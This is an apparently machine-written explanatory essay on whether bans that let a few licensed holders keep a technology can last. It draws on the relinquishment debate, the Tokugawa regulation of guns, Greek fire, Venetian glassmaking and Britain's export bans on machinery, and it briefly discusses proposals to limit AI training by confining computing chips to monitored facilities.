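# Can a ban on a powerful technology last when a few licensed holders keep it?

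## What does it mean to ban a technology but license a few to keep it?

Governments have often banned a dangerous or valuable technology for most people but let a chosen few keep it, such as a guild, a state workshop, a laboratory or a small group of countries. For example, two laboratories are still allowed to keep the smallpox virus, and everyone else has had to give it up. Under such a ban the technology still exists, people still know how to make it, and the permitted holders have reasons to keep it in working order, so the practical question is how long everyone else will go without it.

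Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop, hold or use a technology that is feasible and that someone wants. A licensed enclave is a person, firm, site or state with official permission to keep a technology that others, the outsiders, may not have. Outsiders may have agreed to this by treaty, or they may simply have been ordered to comply.

Unlike a ban with licensed holders, total abolition leaves no one who may lawfully keep the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, so anyone who finds one in a member state has found a breach. If some holders were licensed, the finder would also have to establish whose weapon it was and whether the licence covered it.

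Ordinary safety licensing is different. Anybody who passes the test can get a driving licence, and the state doesn't try to keep the number of drivers small. But safety rules can also keep newcomers out. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the research group AI Impacts, estimates that American safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear power stations tenfold. Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also from AI Impacts, points out that no reactor begun after 1978 came into service until 2023. Older stations went on supplying about a fifth of the country's electricity, so for decades the effect was close to restricting nuclear power to its existing owners, though nobody had intended that.

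Some technologies stay rare because hardly anyone wants them, so a ban on them prevents little. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg attributes the ban's success simply to very low demand.

An invented example illustrates how an enclave works. A king forbids his subjects to make an oil that can burn ships, but licenses one workshop to make it for the navy. The oil needs a resin from trees that grow on a single island. The resin is a chokepoint, a scarce input or production step that everyone who wants the technology depends on. The king's clerks weigh the resin entering the workshop and count the barrels leaving it. These checks are a form of verification, which lets each party learn whether the others are following the rules. Neighbouring rulers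 may insist on sending their own clerks. If a foreman sells the recipe abroad, that is leakage, the passage of materials, designs or skilled people from the enclave to outsiders. A duke who buys the recipe and builds a still in his cellar is attempting a breakout, a move to acquire or advance the technology in breach of the restriction. The master of the licensed workshop can also attempt a breakout, by making a stronger oil than his licence allows.

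### The quarrel over relinquishment

The vocabulary of the modern debate comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired (2000). Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics mainly because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious release could spread without limit. He rejected defensive shields because he thought any shield strong enough to work would be about as dangerous as the threat it guarded against. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option: "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which for him meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

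Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. In his reading, the reasoning was that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so the first country to make them would end up arming its enemies. He also cited the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan from just after the Second World War under which states would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency. That plan is closer to a licensed enclave than to abolition. It led to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the United Nations never adopted.

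Joy expected verification to be difficult. He held that it becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that nuclear technology had been relatively easy to verify because tests were visible and radioactivity could be measured. His three technologies had commercial uses everywhere. Anyone can also copy an idea without the mining and refining that uranium requires.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of this diagnosis and even accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but he disagreed about what he called its granularity. He argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of miniaturisation across countless projects with different aims. He thought a ban on the whole field would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He favoured narrow limits,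 such as a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment.

Another of Kurzweil's examples was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a machine cannot copy itself without fetching instructions from a secure central server. The server is a deliberate chokepoint, and whoever runs it has a licence that nobody else has. Kurzweil's moderate alternative therefore relies on an enclave more plainly than much of what Joy proposed.

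Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that society could cope, putting their damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He answered the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone by arguing that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. This assumes that they would have time to respond. Defenders against computer viruses learned from many small failures, but Joy worried about technologies whose first failure might be very large.

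Max More, a philosopher of the pro-technology movement, raised a different objection in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that voluntary restraint would never bind every company, government and hidden group in the world, and that adding coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". American regulators stopped new nuclear power construction for decades without a police state, which counts against his claim about coercion. But other countries kept building, so the American case doesn't refute his claim that voluntary restraint would never bind everyone.

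The mathematician John von Neumann expressed an older doubt in a 1955 essay that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes at length. He wrote that attempts to keep secret military science apart from open science succeed for only "perhaps half a decade", and that a separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten years. Unlike most claims in this debate, his give specific time spans, so they can be checked against the historical record.

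### A list of 160 cases, and what is wrong with it

Joy and his critics argued from a handful of examples. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collected more and described the results in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Elsewhere, Maas put the full survey at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. One is the flying shuttle, which was introduced only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began never produced a weapon.

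Few of these examples involve a ban with a licensed holder. The flying shuttle doesn't even count as relinquishment, because people can't decide against a device that nobody has thought of. No one kept a ten-gigaton bomb while denying it to others. The Tokugawa restrictions on firearms and the abandoned national nuclear programmes are closer to a ban with a licensed holder, because somebody else kept the technology in those cases.

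A more damaging objection is that weak demand or immature technology explains many of the cases. Maas traces the decline of the electric car after 1900 to a taste for petrol engines, which were seen as more masculine and better suited to touring. Sceptical readers have answered that batteries of the time stored too little energy to compete. Maas also credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But as Sandberg observes, cloud seeding in that war was limited and unreliable. Nobody has achieved militarily useful weather modification since, so states gave up very little by signing.

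A very valuable technology may still not tempt any particular person or company. Heninger studied three restrained technologies with benefits of hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In its summary of his work, AI Impacts acknowledges that much of the benefit would have gone to the public. A drug company, for example, gains little from saving lives with an earlier vaccine if it would have sold the same doses later. The real temptation could have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion, and AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its own catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, is therefore short. The strictest category requires that worry about harms to others, or distant harms, overcame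 a real incentive. The catalogue lists those three cases as investigated and eleven more as only plausible.

Maas concedes much of this, acknowledging that many entries need much more analysis and that the ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. The Verfassungsblog essay grants that motives are hard to recover and that some of the people who cancelled projects thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. It still finds a few cases in which treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk appear to have been decisive. Those cases are enough to refute the claim that states always build whatever would help them. But a list of restraint can't show how often attempts at it succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed.

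### How to tell whether an arrangement has held

The simplest test of such a ban is who has the technology after 10, 50 and 100 years. Permanent success may be too much to expect. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give, unless research effectively stops. If that is even roughly right, a ban delays the technology and should be judged by the length of the delay. Ten years is long enough to test von Neumann's pessimism. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, estimates that most of the historical evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. He thinks this evidence is useful for judging a pause of a century, but much less useful for a pause of a thousand years.

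A count of holders can mislead, because outsiders may have an old version while the licensed holders move ahead. It also matters how many years outsiders take to match what the licensed holders achieve. Outsiders may stay thirty years behind under a leaky ban, yet be a month away from a working device under a ban that nobody has visibly broken.

Outsiders may lack the technology because of the ban, or because they can't afford it, are content with a substitute, or aren't interested. Smuggling and secret workshops are useful evidence because they show that people wanted the technology, as well as that some got around the ban.

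Licence holders need separate attention because they may exceed the terms of their licence even while every outsider obeys the ban. A licence may limit the quantity, the place or the purpose. A laboratory permitted to study a pathogen for vaccines violates its licence if it turns the pathogen into a weapon, even if no sample leaves the building.

Choosing which cases to examine is harder than applying the tests. The Verfassungsblog essay argues that people undercount restraint because they remember failures of arms control and mostly forget the machines that were never built. That is persuasive for technologies nobody built, but with licensed enclaves, people probably overcount the bans that lasted. A surviving enclave has a building, a staff and a legal status, so historians easily notice it. When a ban collapses, the technology becomes ordinary and people forget the ban. Canada banned margarine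 from 1886 to 1949, as Sandberg recalls, yet people rarely think of margarine as a forbidden technology.

Looking only at the bans in force at a given moment makes bans seem more durable than they are. Suppose that rulers announce one new ban every year, and that nine in ten collapse after five years while the tenth lasts a century. After the first century, about four or five short-lived bans (0.9 × 5) and ten long-lived ones (0.1 × 100) would be in force at any moment. Nearly 70 per cent of the bans in force would therefore be long-lived, although only 10 per cent of all bans announced are.

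Secret breaches also make the record of bans look better than it is. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and went on developing the weapons, which Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, admits is a problem for his own case. A list drawn up before that programme came to light would have counted the Soviet Union as compliant. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence of compliance when inspectors had access. Some celebrated successes may hardly have been bans at all. Sandberg finds little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, and suspects that Europeans invented the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness. He judges that none of the bans in his own survey was watertight.

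### Why the question has returned with AI

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Controlling chips might therefore limit training, but a finished model could leak as easily as any other file. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China confine large groups of chips to monitored facilities and forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. These data centres would be enclaves whose operators could keep the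 machines and run existing models but could not carry out the largest training runs, even though the machines would still be capable of them. Supporters of a halt accept that history does not settle whether this could last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work, acknowledges that there are no perfect analogies. The technologies that states have restrained often offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to economies and armies well before its development would have to stop.

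## Did Tokugawa Japan give up the gun?

The Japanese kept a great many guns under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, but for two centuries they seldom shot at one another and hardly changed the guns' design. People who think a society can turn away from a useful weapon often point to Tokugawa Japan. The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. He hoped it would encourage efforts to control nuclear weapons, according to an essay from the Nippon Foundation. Historians of Japan have rejected his main claim, that the country gave up guns.

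### Perrin's account

In 1543 Portuguese traders brought two matchlock muskets, guns fired by a smouldering cord, to the island of Tanegashima. The island's lord bought both and told a swordsmith to copy them. Japan's regional lords, the daimyo, were fighting a long civil war and wanted all the guns smiths could make. Watt (1979), reviewing Perrin's book in *A Giant Step Back*, repeats Perrin's figures that one army brought 10,000 gunners to a battle in 1575 and that some twenty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that by then Japan probably had more and better guns than any European nation.

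The restrictions came after Tokugawa Ieyasu had won the civil war. The blogger lupusyonderboy recounts Perrin's version of events in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. In 1607 the shogunate, the shogun's government, ordered gun and powder makers to move to Nagahama, the district around the gunsmiths' village of Kunitomo, and to clear every order with the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), before filling it. A Commissioner of Guns enforced the rule and approved hardly any orders except the shogun's own. The shogun encouraged the smiths to comply by paying them even when they made nothing, but the pay was low and many took up swordmaking.

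In 1673 the shogunate was still ordering guns, alternating between 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century it alternated between 35 and 250, an average of about 140 guns a year. At that rate the smiths would have needed seventy years to arm the 10,000 gunners of 1575. On this account, Kunitomo was licensed to make guns, supply could be controlled through its skilled smiths, and the daimyo could no longer buy guns.

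Perrin's main explanation was the resentment of the samurai, the hereditary warriors. They had spent their careers mastering the sword, but a peasant with a gun and a little training could now kill them. He also thought that Japan could safely disarm because foreigners considered it too strong to invade. According to Perrin, the country was almost free of guns from 1637 until American warships arrived in 1853.

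### Guns in the villages

Japan still had many guns under the Tokugawa. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together Japanese research on the subject since the 1980s, and notes that a few historians abroad, such as David Howell, have also refuted Perrin. Peasants owned guns in many domains, the territories that the daimyo ruled, and they seem to have owned more than the warriors did. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain, they had over 1,000 in 1687, while the warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

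Some of the comparisons are weaker. For the Mibu domain, Enomoto compares 158 licensed peasant guns in 1863 with the 80 guns that the lord had to keep in store 230 years earlier, in 1633. A handful of local counts also cannot give a national total. But they are enough to refute the claim that guns vanished, and in Kumamoto and on Shiiba mountain the number of guns grew during the years when Perrin thought they were disappearing or already gone.

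Peasants used the guns to hunt, and to kill or frighten off the boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Officials mostly regarded a peasant's gun as a farm tool, sometimes even after a rebellion. In the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, thousands of peasants fought the shogunate's army, and afterwards the lord of the Karatsu domain took 324 firearms from the surviving rebels. His successor returned the guns as soon as he took office in 1639.

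Many writers trace the supposed disarmament to the "sword hunt" of 1588. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan before the Tokugawa came to power, ordered peasants to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. According to Enomoto, the order's second article mentions only swords, and officials mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. Not all local lords followed even this policy. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and fined those who didn't.

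A peasant's gun nominally belonged to the domain, which kept a detailed register, but the village handled everyday control. When one villager asked to keep using his gun for another year, the village refused because it judged him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using, and told the domain when a gun needed repair or replacement to keep the register correct.

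Many guns stayed outside the licensing system. Officials in Matsumoto inspected 1,040 guns and confiscated 500, and in the late 1830s inspectors found unregistered guns in 498 villages in the region around Edo. Most of the owners seem to have wanted them for the same farm work that licensed guns were used for. Getting a licence was slow, and officials did not always grant one.

### The unwritten rule against shooting people

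Perrin was closer to the truth about the use of guns in conflict. In 1610 the shogunate forbade peasants to fight over land or water with bows, spears or firearms, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto cites records of villages that owned hundreds of weapons but held back from fighting their neighbours for fear of this punishment.

Lords and peasants also came to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Peasants who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. They usually wanted lower taxes or other concessions, and rarely meant to overthrow their lord. A lord who shot his own peasants risked losing his legitimacy in their eyes. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the shogunate generally prohibited lords from using firearms against peasants unless the peasants had used them. The Amakusa uprising was one of the few occasions when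 both sides shot to kill.

The rules therefore restricted how people used guns more than whether they had them. Nobody could check in advance what a farmer would aim at, but it was hard to hide a shot fired at a neighbour or an official. The penalty of 1610 fell on the whole village, so a gunman's fellow villagers, who were best placed to stop him, had a strong reason to do so. Villagers also needed weapons less once their domain dealt with the bandits and hostile neighbours they had previously fought off themselves.

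### Why the technology stood still

The claim that gun technology stagnated is largely true. Japanese gunsmiths did not develop the flintlock, the percussion cap or the breech-loading cartridge, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a history published by Japan's ministry of land, transport and tourism (MLIT). The matchlock remained the only handheld firearm until 1854. Smiths did refine it, and those at Kunitomo made barrels lighter and began using screws in the firing mechanism.

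Historians disagree about whether peace or policy caused the gun's decline. Lupusyonderboy quotes Peter Lorge, who holds that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman, who wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended". Alexander Astroth sides with Perrin, arguing that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation.

Peace is the better explanation for the fall in output. The evidence comes from Sakai, a port near Osaka and the other great centre of gunmaking. Yabuta's study of the city's blade and gun smiths, *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (2023), shows that orders declined from 1652 and fell below 500 a year around the 1690s, when the city had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths. The surviving entries for 1708 to 1742 are mostly for repairs. The daimyo still had the guns their ancestors had bought for the civil war, and they were paying to maintain them.

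Orders later recovered. At one Sakai firm, the Inoue house, new orders rose from about 30 a year in the 1750s to more than 200 in the early 1840s. Part of the growth came from hunting guns, which the shogunate had allowed the city's smiths to make for peasants since 1746, but orders from warriors also rose. Yabuta attributes the revival to the shogunate's encouragement of military training in the late eighteenth century and to fear of Russian expansion from the north. The smiths still had to report their orders to the magistrate during the recovery, so the reporting rules can't explain why output had been low.

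Policy did stop at least one invention, a case of relinquishment in the strict sense. In 1818 a Kunitomo smith named Ikkansai saw a broken Dutch air gun in Edo. He took it apart, repaired it in about a month and built his own version the next year. In *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, a student thesis on Kunitomo, Murase reports that the lord who ordered the gun wanted no one to talk about it because he feared the government would ban it. The government banned it in 1820, by which time Ikkansai had made at most 14.

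Samurai contempt for guns explains much less. Warriors studied gunnery as a martial art and displayed guns in their processions. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes guns that served as tools or ceremonial objects, depending on the owner's social status. Class policy also mattered, because it let only warriors use guns as weapons and left peasants to use them as tools for hunting and farming.

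Japan's limits on guns probably could not have lasted if the country had faced foreign attack. From the 1630s the shogunate confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki, and no foreign army attacked Japan for the next two centuries. A daimyo with matchlocks had little to fear from neighbours who had the same weapons. The shogunate knew of flintlocks from Dutch gifts but could ignore them because it had no enemy across the border. Outside competition matters in other cases too.

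### Smiths outside Kunitomo

The makers' monopoly, Perrin's remaining explanation, was much looser than he supposed. Kunitomo was important, with more than 1,000 craftspeople at its peak, but the daimyo could also buy guns from Sakai. In 1842, Sakai's 19 gunsmith houses had regular customers in 239 noble houses, including most of the country's daimyo.

In Sakai the shogunate relied more on monitoring gun orders than on forbidding them. Under rules of 1696, a smith had to report an order for a large-bore gun at once and orders for smaller guns once a month. The guild's elders also had to send a yearly account to the magistrate in Osaka. In 1743 the warden of Osaka castle heard that one daimyo had ordered 800 new guns. Officials summoned the two smiths involved and found that the order was to repair 250 old ones. From then on, smiths had to give written notice of any order for 50 guns or more.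 The purpose of this verification was to find out early if a daimyo was arming for war.

Even the claim that idle gunmakers at Kunitomo received salaries is in doubt. Murase describes a stipend of 174 koku (a measure of rice) that the shogunate granted around 1615. The heads of the guild kept 90 koku, which left the ordinary smiths with very little. The smiths asked for orders instead, even if it meant giving up the stipend, and the shogunate told them to deliver 580 koku worth of guns each year. They had become contractors, and they suffered when the orders later shrank. Some took up metal inlay and others made fireworks.

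A letter dated 1608 promises stipends to keep the smiths from working in other provinces. Murase distrusts it, because it survives only in a record that Kunitomo's leading families submitted in 1812, during a quarrel over their privileges. The letter also mentions four elders, an arrangement that began only after 1633. Part of the evidence for a tight early monopoly may therefore come from families who wanted people to believe in one. The quarrel had started when the Hikone domain ordered a heavy gun directly from Ikkansai and the elders tried to stop him. They took the case to Edo and lost. The judges found that the elders had relied on their privileges and let the village decline.

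Some domains made their own guns. The clearest example in MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* is Sendai, a wealthy northern domain. Its lord covertly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn gunmaking, then set up a secret gun works that operated until the nineteenth century. The skills they learned gave rise to a second supplier that Edo did not control.

The evidence about Satsuma, a powerful domain in the far south, is weaker. Satsuma had a long gunmaking tradition and a distinctive slender gun, but MLIT does not say when the gun was made or that it was made secretly. On a collectors' forum, BIG, Brian and colleagues (2018) repeat a claim that Satsuma made a fortune by evading the shogunate's rules, but they cite no documents. Satsuma probably made guns outside Kunitomo, as Sakai did openly, but it is unknown how many of them broke the rules.

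### Rearmament

The restraint in the villages began to fail before any American ship arrived. As the commercial economy grew in the nineteenth century, more people lost their land, and some became outlaws with illegal guns. From the 1840s villagers increasingly treated their own guns as weapons for defending themselves against gangs of vagrants and masterless samurai. The shogunate had repeatedly forbidden peasants to learn marksmanship between 1805 and 1839, but local authorities now urged villagers to form patrols and rewarded those who drove out gangs.

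Foreign danger ended the technological standstill. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan held Japan's first public demonstration of Western guns and drill. Commodore Matthew Perry's American squadron arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate had nothing to match it. According to the Nippon Foundation essay, the Japanese rushed to buy foreign arms once the ports opened in 1854. The shogunate had to let the daimyo rearm, after two centuries of keeping any of them from growing too strong. Within fifteen years of Perry's arrival, the shogunate fell to a coalition of domains led by Satsuma and Chōshū.

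The old gunsmiths profited only briefly. Those in Sakai took orders for more than 1,500 guns in 1861–63, but their trade collapsed after 1865 as Western rifles replaced the matchlock. The shogunate's orders to Kunitomo had already stopped after 1851, and hardly anyone there studied the new weapons. The licensed makers had preserved an old skill for two and a half centuries, but it was of little use for catching up. Japan had to import the newer weapons because it had not developed its own.

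In his review, Watt doubted that a long peace in a closed feudal country proved that technology can be controlled. His doubt is justified for gun design, because Japan could keep the matchlock only while better-armed foreigners stayed away. It applies less to the village licensing system, which restrained people who had guns at hand and weakened mainly because order at home broke down.

The government that replaced the shogunate introduced its own licensing rules in 1872. That April, 22 Kunitomo smiths petitioned to continue their trade, saying they had no other way to earn a living. Officials gave permission the following year, but only for hunting guns.

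## How long did secrecy and export bans keep weapons and machines in one country?

The lord of Sendai weakened Kunitomo's hold on gunmaking by sending craftspeople there to learn the trade. Three European monopolies were also vulnerable through their skilled workers. For about five centuries, Byzantine warships sprayed enemy ships with a burning liquid called Greek fire, and the empire's rivals may never have copied the whole weapon. Venice led Europe in mirror-making for about 160 years, until France recruited some of its workers. Britain restricted the export of textile machinery for well over a century, but one emigrant had Britain's best-known spinning machines running in America within twenty years of their first use in a water-powered mill.

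### Greek fire

According to the chronicler Theophanes, an architect named Kallinikos fled from Syria to the Byzantine Empire in the 670s and made a "sea fire" that burned the Arab ships threatening its capital, Constantinople. The Byzantines used it again when the Arabs besieged the city in 717–18. Most historians now think the liquid was petroleum mixed with resin. Kokoszko and Leszka's *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire* describes the likely apparatus. The crew heated the liquid in an airtight container, raised the pressure with a pump, and lit the jet as it left a swivelling nozzle. The jet probably reached only about 15 metres.

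The military historian Alex Roland (1995), in *The Technological Fix*, argues that the Byzantine emperors kept the formula for Greek fire in one central arsenal, where they could control access, and divided the rest of the knowledge among specialists. Gizmodo's *Technologies that we've lost* quotes Roland's fuller 1992 account, in which shipwrights built the vessels, smiths installed the cauldrons, chemists brewed the liquid and trained operators worked the nozzles at sea. An enemy who captured any one of these specialists would learn only part of the system.

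Part of this account is conjecture. Roland writes that the bronze workers and ironworkers were "most probably" different people, and calls it only "possible" that none of the craftsmen ever met the operators. The tradition that only one family besides the emperor's knew the whole secret comes from an eleventh-century chronicler, and modern scholars doubt it.

In November 812 the Bulgarian ruler Krum took Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea, and captured 36 siphons, the devices that sprayed Greek fire, with a considerable quantity of the liquid. The Bulgarian historian G. N. Nikolov concludes that the Bulgarians learned the secret that way. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, because the Bulgarians had no navy and the siphons were probably too cumbersome to use on land. The Bulgarians also needed to know how hot to make the liquid and when to open the valve. They might have recognised the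 main ingredients by examining the liquid, but not the proportions. Their first possible use of the weapon came at least 174 years later, during the siege of a fortress called Moria. The Byzantine author who describes the siege mentions torches, resin and some kind of fire-thrower, but not Greek fire.

The Bulgarians therefore probably never had a working weapon. But this doesn't prove that dividing the knowledge worked, because they had no warships and so had little use for a ship's weapon. The Arabs, who had fleets, are a better test. Kokoszko and Leszka mention an allegation that Euphemios, a Byzantine officer in Sicily, revealed the secret to the Arabs. They also quote a ninth-century Latin manuscript that describes a furnace at the front of a ship, a copper vessel heated over it, and a bronze tube for squirting the contents at the enemy. It seems to describe Arab ships. If so, the Arabs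 had something close to the Byzantine system within about two centuries.

Secrecy also limited how the Byzantines could use Greek fire. Roland thinks successive emperors reserved it for the fleet that defended the capital, fearing that the Arabs or a powerful provincial family might otherwise turn it against the city walls. Meanwhile, the Byzantines lost Crete in 826 and an entire fleet off Thasos in 829. But the stock captured at Mesembria, a provincial port, is hard to reconcile with such a strict rule, and Byzantine ships carried the fire up the Danube in 971. The emperors were probably cautious with it, but less so than Roland suggests.

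The princess and historian Anna Komnene described the Byzantines using Greek fire against a Pisan fleet in 1099, but crusaders found no trace of it when they took Constantinople in 1204. Roland believes the Byzantines had lost the secret long before 1204, perhaps as early as the tenth century, though Komnene's account suggests that date is too early. Coups were common in Constantinople, and the few people who knew the recipe may have died without passing it on. Alternatively, Kokoszko and Leszka note that the Byzantines were gradually losing access to the regions that supplied the ingredients. In that case, the recipe would have been useless without oil from the wells around the Black Sea.

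The delay was most valuable in the first fifty years, when Greek fire helped save the capital twice. Later enemies learned to protect themselves without discovering the formula, by staying out of range and covering the vulnerable parts of their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar.

### The glassmakers of Murano

In 1291 Venice ordered glass furnaces out of the crowded city because of the danger of fire. The industry settled on the nearby island of Murano, where officials could also watch the workers. To protect its glass exports, Venice forbade glassmakers to practise their craft abroad, and those who left risked fines, imprisonment and exclusion from the trade at home. Stories of assassins sent after runaways appear in popular histories, but the evidence for them is poor. Glassmakers who stayed had unusual privileges. For example, if a nobleman married a glass master's daughter, their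 children kept their noble rank.

The restrictions never fully stopped glassmakers from emigrating, and Venice's head start in fine tableware lasted roughly a century. Murano's makers perfected *cristallo*, an unusually clear glass, in the mid-fifteenth century, and about a hundred years later emigrants were making close imitations in Antwerp. Giacomo Verzelini, a Venetian who had worked in Antwerp, obtained a royal licence in 1575 to make Venetian-style glass in London. Venice also had a competitor in Altare, a glassmaking town near Genoa whose guild sent its workers abroad. In 1612 the Florentine priest Antonio Neri published a book of glass recipes.

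Venice kept its lead in mirrors longer. Two Murano brothers obtained a privilege to make mirrors of clear glass in 1507, and Venice dominated the European trade until the 1660s. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's chief economic minister, resented the money France spent on Venetian mirrors. In 1665 the French ambassador secretly recruited a group of Murano workers, and Colbert set up a royal company in Paris to employ them. Venetian diplomats tried to get them back with threats and promises of pardon. Two of the workers died in 1667, and unproven rumours of poison spread. Most of the others soon went home.

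The Venetians had been reluctant to teach their French colleagues, so their departure could have ruined the company. But the company joined forces with Richard Lucas de Nehou, a glassmaker in Normandy who could already make good mirror glass. France banned Venetian mirrors in 1672, and French makers supplied the glass for the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles, completed in 1684. A few years later they began casting glass on a flat table, which let them make much larger mirrors than the Venetians could from blown glass.

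Reputation and good raw materials also contributed to Venice's long lead, so secrecy was only part of the reason for it. The confinement probably still made a difference, because a French minister had to organise a secret diplomatic operation to hire a handful of workers.

### Britain's machines and mechanics

Britain's skilled workers and machines were spread across whole counties, so they were harder to watch than those Venice kept on one island. Parliament extended the restrictions over more than a century. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile laws beginning in 1695. A 1718 law punished anyone who enticed artisans abroad. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property and his rights as a British subject.

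The government had good reason to focus on skilled workmen. There were no really reliable textbooks or journals, so bribing a workman was the most effective way to steal an innovation, according to an account published by Grove Atlantic. Officials worried at first about iron founders and watchmakers, and later mostly about textiles. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent several decades recruiting English workmen for the French government and also collected samples of products and tools. Parliament responded with more laws. By 1786 it had restricted exports of equipment for textiles, metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather, and in 1799 it added penalties for enticing coal miners to emigrate.

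Samuel Slater got past these controls in 1789. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and he sailed for New York without revealing his trade. In Pawtucket, Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had bought spinning machines that didn't work properly. Slater built new ones, largely from memory, and had them running by December 1790. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were nineteen years behind.

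The ban explains only part of that nineteen-year gap. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region from 1770 to 1820, found that market forces and technical constraints also determined when manufacturers adopted British machines. The Americans were at war with Britain for eight of those nineteen years, and afterwards they could buy cheap British cloth again.

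Nobody knows how many artisans left illegally. Officials recorded seizures and prosecutions, but people who escaped had no reason to report it. Emigrants could leave by swearing a false oath about their trade, though Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury. In one, Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England with his cutlery tools without swearing falsely. He quoted the satirist Samuel Butler, "He that imposes an oath makes it", and they laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy's evidence comes mainly from the records of the Privy Council and the Board of Trade, which handled these cases. Jeremy concludes that the prohibitions grew more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the officials' ingenuity.

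Parliament ended the ban on artisans' emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting machines. Until 1843, the Board of Trade licensed exceptions case by case. It generally refused licences for the main spinning machines but allowed the export of many machine tools that foreigners could use to build them. A Belgian workshop could therefore lawfully hire Lancashire mechanics and buy English lathes, but it had to smuggle in any spinning machine it wanted to copy. Belgium already had such workshops. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had started building wool-spinning machines there in 1799.

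### Why machine makers and mill owners disagreed

Early textile mills built much of their own machinery, so their owners had little reason to want it exported. By the 1820s, specialist firms in Manchester and elsewhere were building machines for sale, and their interests differed from those of their customers. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many industrialists opposed the export bans because these reduced the market for their products and encouraged other countries to work harder at developing their own.

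The ban hurt British machine makers but at first helped mill owners. Foreign competitors had to use worse or more expensive machines, and British machine makers had fewer customers. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce, which represented many cotton manufacturers, supported free trade in most other goods but defended this ban. It argued that British mills paid higher wages and taxes than their rivals on the Continent and needed better machines to make up for it. That argument was reasonable while the machines stayed in Britain. It grew weaker as workshops opened abroad, because foreign mills could then buy similar machines from them and only the British makers lost sales.

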